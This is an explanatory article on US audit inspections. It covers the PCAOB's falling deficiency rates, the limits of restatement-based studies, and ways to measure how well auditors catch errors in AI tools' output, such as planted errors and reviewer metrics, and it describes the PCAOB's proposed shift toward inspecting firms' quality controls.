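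The blog suggests that the 8% rate reflects leniency. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, about twice as high. According to the blog, the SEC had replaced nearly all of the board and cut its budget and staff. The dates on the reports also look odd. In the previous year, all four had the same February date, but this time KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. The blog suggests that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

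Some evidence goes against the blog's theory. In 2025, before the new board members took office, the PCAOB's acting chair reported that preliminary results for the six largest firms were improving. BDO's and Grant Thornton's rates also fell sharply but stayed above 30%, so inspectors were still finding problems. But the preliminary results don't show how much of the final fall had already appeared by then, and the old board was under political pressure too.

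Harwick's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, could find out more than the public. The law does not stop an audit firm from showing a client the draft of the firm's own inspection report, so the committee could ask which findings are missing from the final version and why.

EY and Deloitte offer another explanation for the improvement. EY called its 5% rate a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and people, and Deloitte credited a "human-led, AI-powered approach". Generative AI probably explains little of the improvement. The 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of financial years ending in 2024, and in summer 2024 the largest firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. Older data-analysis tools, better training or closer supervision could all have contributed, and neither firm has published a comparison that separates their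 effects.

Results from other countries also complicate the firms' explanation. IFIAR surveys inspections of member firms in the same global networks, which share many tools. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of the listed-company audits inspected had at least one finding in the 2025 survey, up from 34% in 2024 and 26% in 2022. These results suggest that having the tools isn't enough, but they don't prove that the tools failed to help, because national regulators select and judge files differently.

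### What inspections have found about technology

PCAOB staff reports on the 2020 to 2022 inspections described two problems in audits that used software to analyse data. Some auditors hadn't made sure the company's data was reliable, and some hadn't properly evaluated the items the software flagged. The 2024 amendments deal with both problems.

Inspectors still find insufficient testing of the data or reports behind substantive tests. It was among the most common Part I.A deficiencies in 2025 at both BDO and Grant Thornton. At PwC, inspectors cited the audit evidence standard, AS 1105, nine times in 2023 and twice in 2025. Neither fact shows whether the auditors were using AI, since a team can also fail to test a report it reads without AI.

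The public reports aren't designed to answer that question. PwC's report breaks down its results by industry, company size and how long the auditor has served the client, but not by whether the team used a data-analysis tool. In 2025 the specialist team, which looks at emerging topics, focused on areas such as work that firms send to offshore service centres and the audit of cash flow statements.

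The PCAOB could collect this information without reviewing more audit files. Its staff have observed that auditors mostly use tools for technology-assisted analysis on revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments (PCAOB, 2024). Inspectors already spend much of their time on revenue and inventory. If they recorded whether each team had used such a tool, and whether a person had investigated its results, the PCAOB could compare deficiency rates. The comparison would be imperfect, because teams may use the tools on harder audits.

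#### When the new rules will show up in inspections

The first full-year audits under the 2024 amendments are of companies whose financial years end in December 2026, including Harwick. A PCAOB staff timeline shows inspectors reviewing audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, with publication planned for mid-2026. On the same schedule, inspectors would review audits of 2026 accounts in the summer of 2027, and the results would be public in mid-2028, or a little later if the 2026 delay happens again.

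Criticisms of the firms' quality controls would take longer to become public. If a report is dated March 2028, the firm has until March 2029 to fix the problems. The PCAOB's staff then recommend whether the board should accept the fix, and this stage has taken between four months and three years. A serious weakness in how a firm approves its AI tools in 2026 might therefore not become public until the early 2030s, by which time the firm will probably have replaced the tools. The weakness would never become public if the firm fixed it in time.

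### Studies that use restatements

Researchers studying whether AI improves audits can't see the audit files, so they often judge audit quality by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If better auditing catches more errors before publication, fewer corrections should follow.

The best-known study of this kind is *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), by Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk. They used more than 310,000 CVs to identify AI specialists at the 36 largest audit firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent investment in AI staff was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of restatement and slightly lower audit fees.

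This evidence is encouraging, but it predates the use of language models in audits. It also measures whom a firm hired rather than what an audit team did with a tool. A firm that hires AI specialists may also be improving in other ways or attracting clients with better records. And the result doesn't show whether any benefit came from the tools or from people checking their output, which is the question for Okafor's manager.

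Restatements are also a slow measure. Someone has to discover the error, and the company has to accept that it is serious enough to correct, which may take years or never happen. A careless audit of correct accounts leads to no restatement. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. The Center offers this as reassurance that deficiencies rarely mean wrong accounts, which is fair, but inspectors who can't see the company's books would also have difficulty finding wrong accounts.

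Restatements are rare, so detecting an improvement takes a very large study. Suppose companies later restate 2% of audited accounts, and a tool reduces that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 10,800 audits with the tool and as many without it. No single firm audits that many listed companies in a year, so a firm that wants to know whether its tool works has to measure something closer to the audit work.

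### Testing the checkers

The six firms in the FRC's review didn't measure how their tools affected audit quality. Several methods could measure this, or at least how well people check the tools' output, but they are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it can measure | Status in the US in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal inspection | Whether the firm finds its own failures | In use; PCAOB inspectors may compare the results with their own |
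| Repeating the work independently | Whether a second person reaches the same answer | PCAOB staff have proposed some for firms' tests of their own controls |
| Planted errors | The share of errors a reviewer catches | Used in experiments; not in the PCAOB's 2026 procedures or the staff's published reform plan |
| Firm and engagement metrics | Whether reviewers had enough time and experience | A research project, after the PCAOB withdrew a rule |

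Internal inspection is the most established method. A firm has partners and staff from outside the team examine some of its completed audits. When the PCAOB reviews the same audits, its findings show how reliable the internal inspectors are. If the PCAOB finds deficiencies in five audits and the firm's inspectors had passed four of them, the firm's clean results on other audits deserve little trust. But both groups start from the same file, and a convincing false note in it could deceive both.

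Repeating the work avoids that problem. A second auditor can read the contracts that Okafor passed, without seeing her answers or the tool's. But reading a set of 299 contracts at 20 minutes each would take about 100 hours. If the tool gets 1% of contracts wrong, the set would contain about three errors, which is too few to show whether Okafor catches half of the tool's mistakes or nearly all of them.

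Planted errors give a much clearer answer for the same effort. The firm could slip 40 wrong answers into the output that Okafor and her colleagues review over a busy season. If they catch 30, the firm can estimate that its reviewers catch about 75% of such errors, with a plausible range of roughly 60% to 86%. Some of the planted errors should be omissions. The experiment described earlier, in which managers reviewed budgets and other documents, used much the same method.

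Planting errors in a live audit is risky because any that stay in the file could cause a wrong conclusion, so somebody has to remove them all before the team relies on the results. A separate exercise on a copy of the data is safer, but reviewers who know it is an exercise will probably be more careful than usual. The firm could tell staff that it plants errors from time to time without telling them when, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer signs. Reviewers would still see more errors than normal, which may keep them alert and raise their catch rate above its usual level.

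Metrics are easier to collect but less direct, because they can show whether a manager had time to review a file but not whether the manager used that time well. In February 2025 the PCAOB withdrew a rule that would have required firms to report standard figures about themselves and their audits. Many of the largest firms had opposed it. The PCAOB's agenda page now lists the subject as research. Staff plan to find out which figures firms already track and which ones investors and audit committees would use, and may use some of them in inspections.

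For AI-assisted work, two figures would be more useful than the number of people trained or licences used. One is how often reviewers change the tool's answers, compared with how often independent checks find it wrong. If reviewers at Harwick's audit firm change 0.1% of answers and independent checks find 1% wrong, the reviewers are missing at least nine errors in ten. The other is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Firms could manipulate either figure by choosing easy cases, so an inspector would need to see how they produced them.

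### Inspecting the firm as well as the file

The PCAOB's new leaders want to change what inspectors look at. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Chair Logothetis called this the board's top priority and said inspectors should use firms' own assessments to find risky clients. The PCAOB published staff discussion papers on the plan in August, after meetings with an outside advisory council (PCAOB, 2026). The board hasn't adopted any of them.

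Under the plan, staff would first assess the risk at each firm, using factors such as its past inspections, staff turnover, private equity ownership and use of AI. They would then test the firm's most important quality controls, which are likely to include controls over AI. They could rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own tests and repeat only some of them, but would do all the testing themselves at a higher-risk firm.

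The risk assessment would also determine how many audits inspectors open. In the PCAOB staff's illustration for firms inspected every year, a lower-risk firm would have 10 to 25 ordinary reviews and a higher-risk one 25 to 60. Each Big Four firm had 64 in 2025. Staff would add some targeted reviews and open further files to test controls, so the total might not fall, and Logothetis has said it could rise. *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council* (Bramwell, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the PCAOB was considering inspecting particular audits less and grading firms' quality controls more.

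Shared software is a good reason for the change. If the contract reader has a fault, inspectors can find it most efficiently at head office, where the firm tested and approved the tool. An inspector who reads the approval records can ask what kinds of contract the firm tested and whether anyone retested the tool after an update, while Harwick's file shows only one client's results. The Center for Audit Quality also supports more attention to quality controls, though it represents the firms that might face fewer reviews of individual audits as a result.

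Logothetis also argues that the present reports don't change behaviour. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*, he had heard that audit committees had "tuned out the PCAOB", and an investor called the reports "very noisy". The staff's plan would replace Parts I.A to I.C with a scale from "audit failure" to little or no improvement required. This would help readers distinguish a missing test from a missing form. But some findings that now count in Part I.A would move to the middle of the scale, so a lower rate of audit failures after the change wouldn't show that audits had improved.

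The main objection is that quality controls can look sound on paper while the work is poor. BF Borgers's files had the required signatures, and Carillion's audit had specialists, reviewers and warnings on record. Inspectors still need to open enough audits to find out whether the controls work. Suppose a fault in a tool has spoiled 3% of a firm's audits. A random selection of 64 audits has an 86% chance of including at least one spoiled audit, compared with 53% for a selection of 25 and 26% for a selection of 10. If inspectors open fewer audits, their testing of controls at head office would have to be good enough to make up for the lower chance of finding a spoiled one.

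A shift towards quality controls could also make inspections less public. The law requires the PCAOB to publish findings about individual audits but to keep criticisms of quality controls confidential while the firm has a chance to fix them, and the staff's plan can't change that. If inspectors find a faulty contract reader through its approval records instead of a client's file, Harwick's shareholders may never hear about it.

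Regulators also face practical difficulties. Each firm chooses when to do its annual evaluation of its own quality controls. In the staff's example, inspectors stop collecting evidence on 31 August, so they can use the results of a March evaluation in that inspection, but can use the results of one done at the end of September only in the next. Inspectors also need to understand the tools. Logothetis has said that audit firms have spent millions or even billions of dollars on their systems, and that the PCAOB's staff need better technological skills.

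The PCAOB is starting to use AI itself. About 90% of its inspection data is unstructured, mostly in Word and Excel files. In June 2026 the staff began testing AI assistants that help with comment forms and with evaluating firms' quality controls. One of their long-term aims is for AI to make the first pass through an inspection, with people following up and finalising the results. An inspector who starts from the AI's findings would have the same difficulty as Okafor had with her contracts, and would need to read some of the files in which the AI found nothing wrong.
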